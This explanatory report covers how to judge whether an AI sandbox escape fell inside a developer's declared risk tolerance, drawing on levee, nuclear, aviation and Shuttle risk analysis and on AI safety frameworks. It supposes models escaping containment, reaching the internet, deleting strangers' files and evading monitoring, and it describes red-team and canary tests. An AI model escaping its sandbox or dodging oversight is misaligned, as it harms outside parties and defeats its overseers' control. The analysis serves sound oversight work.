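# Judging whether an AI containment failure fell inside its declared risk tolerance

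## What does it mean for a containment failure to fall inside a risk tolerance?

Artificial intelligence (AI) containment is the set of technical and human controls meant to keep a model's actions inside a permitted environment. That environment is usually a sandbox, an isolated space where the model can run programs and edit files without touching anything outside. A containment failure occurs when the model acts outside the permitted environment, for example by reaching a website that the sandbox should have blocked. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, both disclosed such failures in 2026.

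Developers contain models at several stages. Before release, they test capabilities such as breaking into computer systems, which requires giving the model something to attack. During training, a model may attempt similar tasks many thousands of times, and nobody knows beforehand which tactics it will find. Developers also use models inside the company as agents, programs that carry out long tasks such as writing software with little supervision. In capability tests, developers often turn off some of the ordinary safeguards. If a model refuses to write attack code, testers learn little about whether it could, so they use a version that doesn't refuse, or remove the filters that would block its answers. The sandbox then has to provide protection that would come from several safeguards in a public product.

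A developer can eliminate the chance of a containment failure only by not running the model. Software has undiscovered flaws, staff misconfigure networks, and many tasks need some connection to the outside, such as a service for downloading code. The risk that remains after accounting for all safeguards is called residual risk. The term is common in flood protection. *What Levees Do and Do Not Do*, from the American Geosciences Institute, uses it for the flood risk that persists even with levees in place. A developer that says in advance how much residual risk it will accept has a declared risk tolerance. If a model later gets out, somebody has to determine whether the developer had accepted the risk of an event like this one or whether something had gone wrong with the declaration.

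### Safety cases

A risk tolerance is only a statement of what the developer would accept. The argument that a particular system stays within it is called a safety case. Following a British defence standard, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

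*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. Developers in these industries used to assure safety by following specific product design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave developers no reason to examine the safety of the system as a whole. A safety case instead presumes that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

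A safety case has four components: objectives that define "safe enough", arguments for why the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope that sets out the conditions under which all of this holds. In an illustrative sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The scope names the model, the people who can use it and a margin for expected gains in capability, and the developer must write a new case once the model's gains exceed that margin. Scope matters after an accident because, if staff have changed the sandbox since they wrote the case, the old argument may not apply to the system that failed. A safety case differs from a safety framework, which is a company's general policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from all its most capable models.

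For containment, AISI gives the example of a red team, a group that tries to break the controls around a model as an attacker would. The safety case would have to specify the environment, the controls and what the team may do, such as whether it can retry after a failed attempt. The team's failure to break out is evidence of safety only if there is reason to think that the team was capable and had an incentive to succeed. AISI wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those available then. Buhl and colleagues cite older criticism that safety cases give false assurance because a good one is very hard to write or review. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, although most practitioners consider it effective.

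### The hundred-year flood

Flood defences show how a risk tolerance works. In the 1960s the United States government set such a tolerance when it based its flood insurance programme on the 100-year flood, which has a 1 in 100 chance of being equalled or exceeded in any one year. The US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* describes the choice as a balance between protecting the public and regulating too strictly. A levee that meets this standard will hold back the 100-year flood, but a larger flood may go over the top. *What is a levee?* (2020), from the US disaster agency FEMA, warns that this is always possible, however well the levee is built.

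The likelihood of a failure depends on exposure, the amount of activity over which one counts the risk. If the chance in each year is *p* and the years are independent, the chance of at least one event in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a hundred-year flood, *p* is 1%, so the chance of at least one during a thirty-year mortgage is 26%. The expected number of events also grows with the number of places. USGS operates more than 7,500 river gauges, so about 75 of them should record a hundred-year flood in an average year. A flood in the second year of a levee's life therefore does not prove that the engineers made a mistake.

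The same arithmetic applies to a sandbox, with agent runs in place of years. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure over 10,000 runs is about 63%. Real runs are not independent, since they may share a model and a sandbox flaw, in which case failures would tend to cluster.

Suppose a contractor builds a levee on weak soil to save money, and its real chance of failing is 1 in 10 each year. It has a 90% chance of surviving its first year and a 59% chance of surviving its first five, and the officials who approved it will look prudent until it fails.

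When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the levees failed in more than one way. The storm surge was the highest ever measured in North America. The official inquiry, whose draft report the National Academies reviewed, attributed four breaches to the design of the foundations and all the other major ones to water flowing over the top and eroding the structure. *Army Corps Admits Design Flaws in New Orleans Levees*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the primary breaches at three canals happened while the water was still several feet below the tops of the walls. Those walls failed under less force than their designers had planned for, so no tolerance for extreme floods could excuse their failure. The levees that the surge overtopped are harder to judge, because they may have met their specification, but their subsequent erosion raises the question of whether that specification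 was adequate.

The figure of 1 in 100 is an estimate. For one river in Missouri, USGS estimates with 90% confidence that the hundred-year flood would reach between 20.6 and 22.85 feet. New buildings upstream or a shift in the climate can change that height, so a levee that met the standard when it opened may fall short twenty years later, even if the levee itself hasn't changed.

### Three questions about a failure

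To ask whether a failure was "inside the tolerance" is to ask several things at once:

1. Was the event of a kind and severity that the tolerance covered?
2. Was the true risk as low as declared?
3. Was the process that produced and maintained the declaration sound?

An investigator can determine whether the declaration covered the event by comparing the event with the declaration's wording, if that wording is specific enough. The true risk is the rate at which failures would occur if the developer repeated the same activity very many times under the same controls. It is harder to determine because nobody observes that rate directly. To judge the process, the investigator needs records of what staff tested, what they knew, and whether anybody revisited the number when conditions changed. A fault in that work is a process failure, whether or not harm followed.

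The answers can disagree in every combination. The table gives an example of each, using a hypothetical developer that declares a tolerance of 1 in 100 per year for a model under test contacting the open internet, provided that the model changes nothing on other people's systems.

| What happened | Event covered? | Risk as low as declared? | Process sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model loads a public web page. The true risk was below 1 in 100, but a manager had copied the figure from another company without testing anything. | Yes | Yes | No |
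| A model loads a public web page through a flaw in widely used software. The flaw made escape much likelier than 1 in 100, and careful outside testers had missed it. | Yes | No | Yes |
| A model loads a public web page because an engineer opened the firewall for one test and forgot to close it. Nobody had recalculated the risk. | Yes | No | No |
| A model gets online and deletes a stranger's files. The risk of internet contact was below 1 in 100, and staff had taken every reasonable step to prevent damage. | No | Yes | Yes |
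| A model gets online and deletes a stranger's files. The risk of internet contact was below 1 in 100, but managers had ignored a warning that the sandbox held working passwords. | No | Yes | No |
| A model deletes a stranger's files after escaping through a flaw that careful testers had missed and that made escape much likelier than 1 in 100. | No | No | Yes |

In a narrow sense, a failure is inside the tolerance whenever the declaration covers it. A developer that calls a failure an accepted risk normally means more than this, since the public will take it to imply that the number was right and that somebody had good grounds for it. This distinction matters in practice. The escape itself would not reveal that the manager had copied a figure, and the same habit could produce a badly wrong number for the next model. If competent testers instead missed an obscure flaw, there may be nobody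 to blame, but the developer still needs a new estimate and a repaired sandbox.

### How knowing the outcome distorts judgement

Investigators begin work after the event, and psychologists have found that knowing the outcome biases people's judgement in two ways. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out, even when the person judging knows everything the decision maker knew, so it mostly affects judgements of whether the process was sound. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an event has happened, that it was more likely than it seemed beforehand, so it mostly affects judgements of whether the true risk was as low as declared.

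Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania short accounts of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the risk was 8% in both versions. Of the eight students the experimenters asked, seven said outcomes should not count, but their ratings still showed outcome bias.

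A later experiment in the same series paired better reasoning with a worse outcome. Another student chose between an ordinary deck of cards, half of them red, and a mystery deck of unknown mix. A red card won money for both players. The student tried the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes more sense after a black card than after a red one, so a student who switched after losing had reasoned better than one who switched after winning. Yet of the participants who changed their minds about letting this student choose for them again, 13 of 14 became more willing after the wins, and 12 of 15 became less willing after the losses.

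The original sample was small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending, and found a larger effect. Lewis and Simmons (2020) point out that people also rate unwise decisions favorably when they end well. Building the levee on weak soil is such a decision as long as the levee holds, and so is any developer's use of a poor sandbox that has not leaked yet.

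Outcomes still have some value as evidence. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is fair evidence of a bad decision when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew, and more so when the decision maker has a motive to hide it. An outsider judging an AI company's accident with few of the company's records is often in that position. The outcome should count for less as more records become available.

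The classic study of hindsight bias is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Participants read a passage of about 150 words, in one case about the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. Some were also told, often falsely, which outcome had occurred. English-speaking participants who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, participants who were told an outcome had occurred gave it a higher probability than those who weren't, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

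In a second experiment, Fischhoff told people to answer as if they did not know the ending. The gap was still 9.2 points, not significantly smaller. Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. Participants who had read that the British won gave much more weight to a line about officers learning caution after sharp reverses than those who had read that the Gurkhas won. An investigator who reads old logs after an escape runs the same risk, since an ambiguous entry can start to look like a clear warning.

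The evidence for hindsight bias is mixed. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's study, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. The bias could be a particular concern for containment, because the shift in Fischhoff's data was proportionally greatest for the outcomes that had seemed least likely. But the lowest starting probability in that data was about 6%, and declared tolerances may be far lower.

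When a verdict depends on whether a probability exceeds a threshold, even a modest shift in the estimate can reverse it. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the effect of hindsight on such a verdict. A city could pay $100,000 a year for a bridge operator who would prevent a flood costing $1 million, so the expense was justified only if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10%. Among students who heard the evidence as a planning question, 24% wanted the operator. Among those who heard practically the same evidence at a mock trial after a flood, 57% held the city liable for not having hired one. In another version of the trial, the judge warned jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine other ways events could have gone, and 56% still found against the city. Kamin and Rachlinski note that the studies which did reduce the bias had made people state reasons for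 other outcomes or list facts supporting them, whereas their own jurors only had to think about other outcomes. The participants were 76 Stanford undergraduates who judged alone, and a trial may invite blame in a way that a planning meeting does not.

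## How do nuclear power, aviation and other industries set a risk budget?

The hypothetical developer with a tolerance of 1 in 100 chose that number arbitrarily. Industries in which one accident can kill many people have had to justify their tolerances and then divide them among thousands of parts. A risk budget is a numerical tolerance divided among causes, systems or periods.

### Choosing the number

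The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its 1986 safety goals for reactors on the risks people already faced. For people living near a plant, the risk of dying from cancer because of the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Their risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of prompt death from other accidents. About 1 in 2,000 Americans died in an accident each year at the time, so the limit for prompt deaths came to about 1 in 2 million per year.

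Nobody can measure a risk that small directly, so the NRC uses earlier stages of an accident as stand-ins. Its benchmarks are 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for core damage, in which the fuel overheats and begins to melt, and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave. The 1986 statement had proposed 1 in a million for any large release, but the staff struggled to define "large". The goals were not a regulation, but they influenced how the NRC decides whether to require upgrades at existing plants.

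The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses two limits on a person's risk of death per year. The upper limit is 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, and the lower limit is 1 in a million for both. Above the upper limit, a company must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which deals with sites that could have major chemical accidents. Below the lower limit, it can usually rely on up-to-date codes and good practice. Between the two, a risk is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. A company can therefore stay well under the upper limit and still fail in its duty by leaving out a safeguard it could easily have afforded.

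HSE first developed this approach for nuclear power and extended it to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), though HSE does not apply exactly the same limits to every risk. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, the risk consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues object to how companies use the published targets. For example, the limits cover all the hazards a person faces at a site, so a company has to divide them among those hazards before it can judge any single kind of accident.

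Aviation regulators set a limit for each way an aircraft's systems can fail, and the limit is stricter where the consequences are worse. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) allows a failure that might injure passengers about once in 100,000 flight hours. A failure that would kill or seriously injure a small number of them may occur about once in 10 million flight hours. A catastrophic failure, with multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable", or about once in a billion flight hours.

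That last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused 10% of them. They wanted Concorde to improve on this, so they required all its system failures together to cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. Analysing every hazard to show that an aircraft met this limit was impractical, so the regulators later assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 potentially catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, one per billion flight hours. The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and has kept it because the safety record with these methods has been acceptable.

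The limit applies to each kind of failure separately, so the total risk grows with the number of kinds. Suppose a fleet flies 50 million hours in its lifetime. One kind of failure at the limit would have a 5% chance of ever happening, but 100 such kinds would be expected to cause five catastrophes. The FAA does not treat its figures as a goal or a forecast for the accident rate.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets targets for the safeguard itself. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), for which the software company itemis gives these bands:

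| Level | Chance of failing when needed (rarely used safeguards) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequently or constantly used safeguards) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

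The sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs explains in a manual that a safeguard counts as rarely used if it is needed no more than once a year, and that an emergency shutdown is a typical example. Safety integrity levels (SILs) limit the probability of failure per demand for rarely used safeguards and the rate of failure per hour for others, so a SIL 2 rating means little until one knows which measure applies.

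### Probabilistic risk assessment, step by step

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate whether a system meets such a target. They list the ways the system can fail and combine their probabilities. The engineering company ABB gives a small example with a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by boiling them. Cooling water condenses the vapour. If the water stops, the pressure rises, and the column may rupture and cause a fire.

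The analysis starts from an initiating event, the first thing to go wrong. Here, that event is the loss of cooling water, which has a frequency of 0.1 per year, or once in ten years.

An event tree then traces what could happen next. It splits at each safeguard into a branch where the safeguard works and a branch where it fails. In the example, four safeguards each fail one time in ten: the design of the column, its control system, its alarms, and restrictions on who may be nearby. A pressure relief valve fails one time in 100. On the worst path through the tree they all fail, and the frequency of that path is the product:

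0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per year

An accident expected once in 10 million years has a frequency of 10⁻⁷ per year. Adding an automatic shutdown that fails one time in 100 reduces that to 10⁻⁹ per year, or once in a billion years.

The 1 in 100 chance that the shutdown fails may come from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. Suppose the shutdown needs a sensor, a computer and a valve, and their chances of failing are 0.4%, 0.1% and 0.5%. Any one of these faults is enough to prevent the shutdown, so the chances add up to about 1%. If engineers install a second sensor and either can trigger the shutdown, the chance that both sensors fail is 0.4% × 0.4%, or 0.0016%, if they fail independently. The shutdown's total chance of failure then falls to about 0.6%. Minimal cut sets are the smallest sets of faults that would cause the failure. Here the valve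 alone is one, and the two sensors together are another.

Next, the analyst adds up the frequencies of the paths from different initiating events. ABB's example also includes a failure of the steam control loop. That path has one fewer safeguard, presumably because a control system that caused the problem cannot also count as protection against it. Its frequency is 10⁻⁸ per year, so it contributes ten times as much risk as the loss of cooling water.

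The last step is to put a range around the result. The figure of 10⁻⁹ a year is the product of seven numbers. Suppose the analyst is 90% confident that each is right to within a factor of three. If the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 18 in each direction, which gives a 90% range from once in 18 billion years to once in 55 million years. If all seven numbers are too low by a factor of three, perhaps because they came from the same optimistic source, the true frequency is about 2,200 times the estimate.

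Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose instead that the control system, the alarms and the shutdown all read the same pressure sensor, which is stuck one time in 1,000. A stuck sensor would disable all three, so the frequency of a fire after a loss of cooling water would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, eleven times the original estimate. A single fault that disables several safeguards is called a common-cause failure.

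### Dividing the target

Engineers set a budget by working backward from the accident rate they will accept. If a company will accept a fire from lost cooling water once in a billion years, and the other safeguards limit it to once in 10 million, then the shutdown may fail at most once in every 100 times it is needed, which is the strict end of SIL 1. Similarly, the NRC's benchmarks of 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 a year for a large early release imply that the reactor building and emergency systems must prevent such a release in nine out of ten core-damage accidents.

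An investigator can check a divided budget before an accident happens. If tests show that the shutdown fails once in 20 demands, the shutdown has exceeded its share of the budget, even if the column has never caught fire. The company then has to improve the shutdown, make up the missing protection elsewhere, or admit that it is running a higher risk than it declared.

### Why regulators don't rely on the calculation alone

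Under the FAA's guidance, designers must assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however unlikely, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. A narrow exception covers failures that any experienced person would agree won't happen, but designers may not use a probability calculation to claim it. The design also needs independent backups, physical separation between systems, warnings to the crew and a margin for unforeseen conditions.

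The guidance includes an example of a design that meets the numerical target but is still unacceptable. Its fault tree has seven minimal cut sets with a combined probability of about 0.9 in a billion per flight hour, just inside the limit for a catastrophic failure. But one cut set includes a part that can stay broken for 1,000 hours before anybody finds out. An aircraft with this fault is one further failure away from catastrophe. The part fails at a rate of 4 per million hours, so the chance that it is broken can reach 0.4%, above the FAA's limit of 0.1%. Checking the part every 250 hours would bring it within that limit.

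Software is another reason for caution, because the SIL numbers apply to random hardware failures, as itemis explains, and nobody can meaningfully put a probability on a mistake in a specification or a program. Engineers can measure how fast valves wear out, but a programming mistake is present from the start and causes the same failure whenever the right conditions arise. IEC 61508 therefore adds requirements for how developers work. ABB also lists limits on the architecture, such as how many hardware faults the system must be able to tolerate. Many sandbox failures would come from specification or programming mistakes.

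Nuclear regulators also combine the two approaches. The NRC calls its system "risk-informed" and uses PRA results alongside engineering judgement. In the UK, even a company whose risk is in the lowest of the three regions must show that it follows relevant good practice.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full-scale PRA was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975). Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, led the study and proposed to estimate the risk of a reactor accident by adding up the probabilities of countless chains of component failures. Stephen Hanauer, an official at the NRC's predecessor agency, found this persuasive but worrying. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" he asked, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year,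 with an uncertainty factor of five, which gives a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000.

The NRC later asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that the range around it was too narrow. They did not have time to calculate a better one.

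Some of the problems were with the data, as the study sometimes derived a whole probability distribution from a few data points. It also examined only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without estimating how much uncertainty this added. One of the two had an automatic pump trip that reduced the calculated chance of one type of core melt by a factor of ten, but many reactors in 1975 lacked one.

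Some of the statistics were also wrong. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 disabled the last four of eleven pressure relief valves after five and a half hours, when the shared tank of compressed air that powered them ran out. The study's staff treated the time of this failure as random and calculated a 63% chance that it would have come sooner. Lewis and colleagues compare this with a car that has travelled 250 miles on one tank of fuel. The same method would give it a 15% chance of travelling 500 miles on the next.

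Other errors made the reactors look more dangerous than they were. The study gave little credit to operators who improvise during an accident, though improvisation saved the reactor at Browns Ferry. The reviewers thought the study had probably underrated such help, but they could not say whether this outweighed the omissions that made the reactors look safer.

The nuclear industry disagreed with the review about the direction of the error. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average was most likely too high by a factor of 12. But it agreed with the study's critics that the error range was too small, by a factor of 13 in its estimate. In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen also accepted that the range was too small. The anti-nuclear group WISE quotes an NRC statement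 that the agency "does not regard as reliable" the study's estimate of the overall risk.

Lewis and colleagues still judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more widely. They recommended it mainly for comparing risks and finding weak points, and advised against using it to calculate absolute probabilities without adequate data. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply it well enough to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already shown. The group also found the report so hard to follow that outside experts could not properly check it.

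Estimates still varied long afterwards. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group that often criticises the industry, describes two plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. The newer one was originally estimated to be about 13 times as likely to have an accident as the older one. After recalculation, the ratio fell to two.

### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on one flight ranged from roughly 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

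The managers' figure did not come from the flight record, in which 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle also had two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that on a flight with people aboard the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials seem to have used their tolerance, which is what the probability ought to be, as an estimate of what it was.

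The estimates for the main engines were just as far apart:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of engine failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman made his own rough estimate from the operating record. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and failed seriously perhaps 16 times, with only three of the failures in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess comes to a 1 in 500 chance of a surprise per engine per mission, not counting problems engineers already knew about.

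Managers also took earlier successes as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded some of the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the solid-fuel rockets, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. Any erosion meant the joint was behaving in a way nobody fully understood, and the erosion might be much worse on the next flight.

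The Shuttle flew 135 missions before it retired in 2011, and two of them ended with the loss of the vehicle and crew. If the risk of loss was 1 in 100 per mission, one or two losses were to be expected, whereas at 1 in 100,000 the chance of two or more would have been about one in a million.

### Missing paths and common causes

In these cases, analysts repeatedly left out a path to failure or treated safeguards as independent when one cause could defeat several. The Browns Ferry fire involved both faults. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks started the fire, which burned through cables serving several safety systems meant to back each other up. The plant had violated its own rules on keeping those cables apart. At the worst point, the reactor's only source of water was a pump meant for another purpose and too small for the long term. The *Reactor Safety Study* came out seven months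 later and analysed the fire in an appendix, but readers would not have learned from it that fire was an important cause of accidents.

No analyst can prove that a list of failure paths is complete. Lewis and colleagues argue that, in practice, the analyst must show with reasonable assurance that the missing paths add little to the total risk. Some of them thought unknown paths would at most multiply the study's result by a small factor. Others had "a nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up, and the reactors' operating history could not yet show which view was right.

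A common cause of failure most distorts risk estimates that rely on several safeguards. If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a probability of 1 in 100, its probability is one in a million. Engineers also get plenty of warning, because the first two failures occur together about 100 times for every accident. If the failures share a cause, all three may occur together without that earlier warning. Suppose two backup pumps each fail one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together one time in a million. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that also disables the other, both fail about one time in 10,000. Adding a third identical pump would barely help, because the shared cause would probably disable it too.

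*Challenger* also fits this pattern. Each joint had a second rubber ring as a backup, but the cold on the morning of the launch stiffened both. In 2011 the tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan flooded the emergency generators of several reactors at once.

The *Reactor Safety Study* accounted for common causes only within accident paths that its staff had already selected for other reasons. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that a common cause could make a path important even though the staff had discarded it as too unlikely. Since nobody could list all the combinations of failures, they recommended defending against the events that start them, such as fires, earthquakes, floods, massive electrical failures and human error. In aviation, the FAA's guidance treats any set of failures that the designer cannot show to be independent as a single failure, and no single failure may be catastrophic.

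## What have AI companies declared they will tolerate?

AI companies set out the risks they will accept in their safety frameworks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed such documents in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve of them. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain no limit comparable to the NRC's 1 in 10,000 per year for core damage. They consist mostly of definitions of severe harm, descriptions of dangerous capabilities and rules about who decides, so an investigator has to work with these.

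### How much harm counts

OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose current version dates from April 2025, is a policy the company wrote for itself. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. When it published the second in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the first as still "the foundation" of its approach.

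The two documents set very different thresholds for harm, with dollar amounts that differ by a factor of at least a hundred. The Preparedness Framework defines harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Governance Framework covers any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

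Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has no such figure. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and gives existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples. It covers legal definitions in separate documents.

A risk tolerance consists of a severity threshold and a probability. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues specified a number of deaths and a yearly probability. OpenAI's definition includes only a severity threshold, so it would read the same whether the company accepted a one in a thousand chance of killing 50 people or a one in a billion chance.

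Most containment failures would also do far less damage than any of these definitions require. For example, an agent might leave its sandbox and copy a stranger's files, and the victim might spend $20,000 on repairs. The Governance Framework lists a model "evading the controls of a model developer or user" as a form of loss of control, but within a list of ways severe harm could come about.

### How likely is too likely

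OpenAI's frameworks describe acceptable risk in words. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. A model with "Critical" capability, the next level up, also needs them during development. The Governance Framework requires residual risk to be within "acceptable levels".

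To decide whether it is, OpenAI tests the model, compares the results with a set of capability tiers, adds a safety margin and makes what it calls a holistic judgement. One margin it mentions is treating a model as having crossed a threshold when testers could not rule that out. OpenAI also writes that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It may therefore have internal figures, but the framework does not give the probability of harm at which OpenAI would refuse to go ahead.

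The tiers are a poor substitute for that probability. In the second of three tiers for loss of control, a model can reliably evade detection and can exploit gaps in monitoring if it has an incentive to. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. Even a well-tested tier would describe only the model, and the same model is much less likely to escape from a machine with no network connection than from one with a badly configured firewall.

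The numbers in these documents mostly measure capability too. One of OpenAI's signs of Critical self-improvement is that AI produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic has a similar threshold based on a doubling of the rate of AI progress. These numbers determine when a company needs stronger safeguards, but not how often the safeguards may fail.

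One procedure in the Preparedness Framework comes closer to a risk budget. OpenAI identifies safeguards for each way that severe harm could occur, along with a method of measuring each safeguard's efficacy and an "efficacy threshold". The threshold resembles the failure limit for the distillation column's automatic shutdown. If a sandbox had such a threshold, an investigator could test the sandbox against it before or after an escape. But OpenAI gives no values for these thresholds in the framework.

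OpenAI's Preparedness Framework suggests ways to test a sandbox, such as having a red team attack it or running a "canary evaluation", in which the model tries to get past a simpler and weaker version of the controls. If the model fails, that is some evidence that the real controls will hold, provided it was trying and the two versions don't share a flaw. OpenAI presents these tests as illustrations and does not commit to using them. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objected that the passages on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

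Without a number, much depends on who decides. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they choose, then decides whether to accept the residual risk, and can do so without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Anthropic used to have a commitment closer to a tolerance. Until version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026, it was committed to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped this commitment because the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful company paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It now publishes what it thinks the whole industry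 should do, but says it cannot commit to following those recommendations if other companies don't.

In place of the old commitment, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must analyse the "remaining absolute risk" (Anthropic's term for residual risk) from each threat, give an overall assessment, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision.

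Britain's HSE also weighs costs against benefits, but only below an upper limit that applies almost regardless of cost. Anthropic's policy has no such limit, so in principle a large enough benefit could justify any level of risk. As a partial exception, if Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

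Anthropic (2026) says on its web page about the policy that the Risk Reports "quantify risk". The policy itself doesn't require a numerical estimate and has no scale that defines words such as "low" or "moderate", so the meaning of a rating depends on the report it appears in.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. Before releasing a model that has reached one, the company reviews a safety case explaining how it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. "Manageable" raises the same difficulty as "acceptable", but the safety case should at least give an investigator a written argument to examine.

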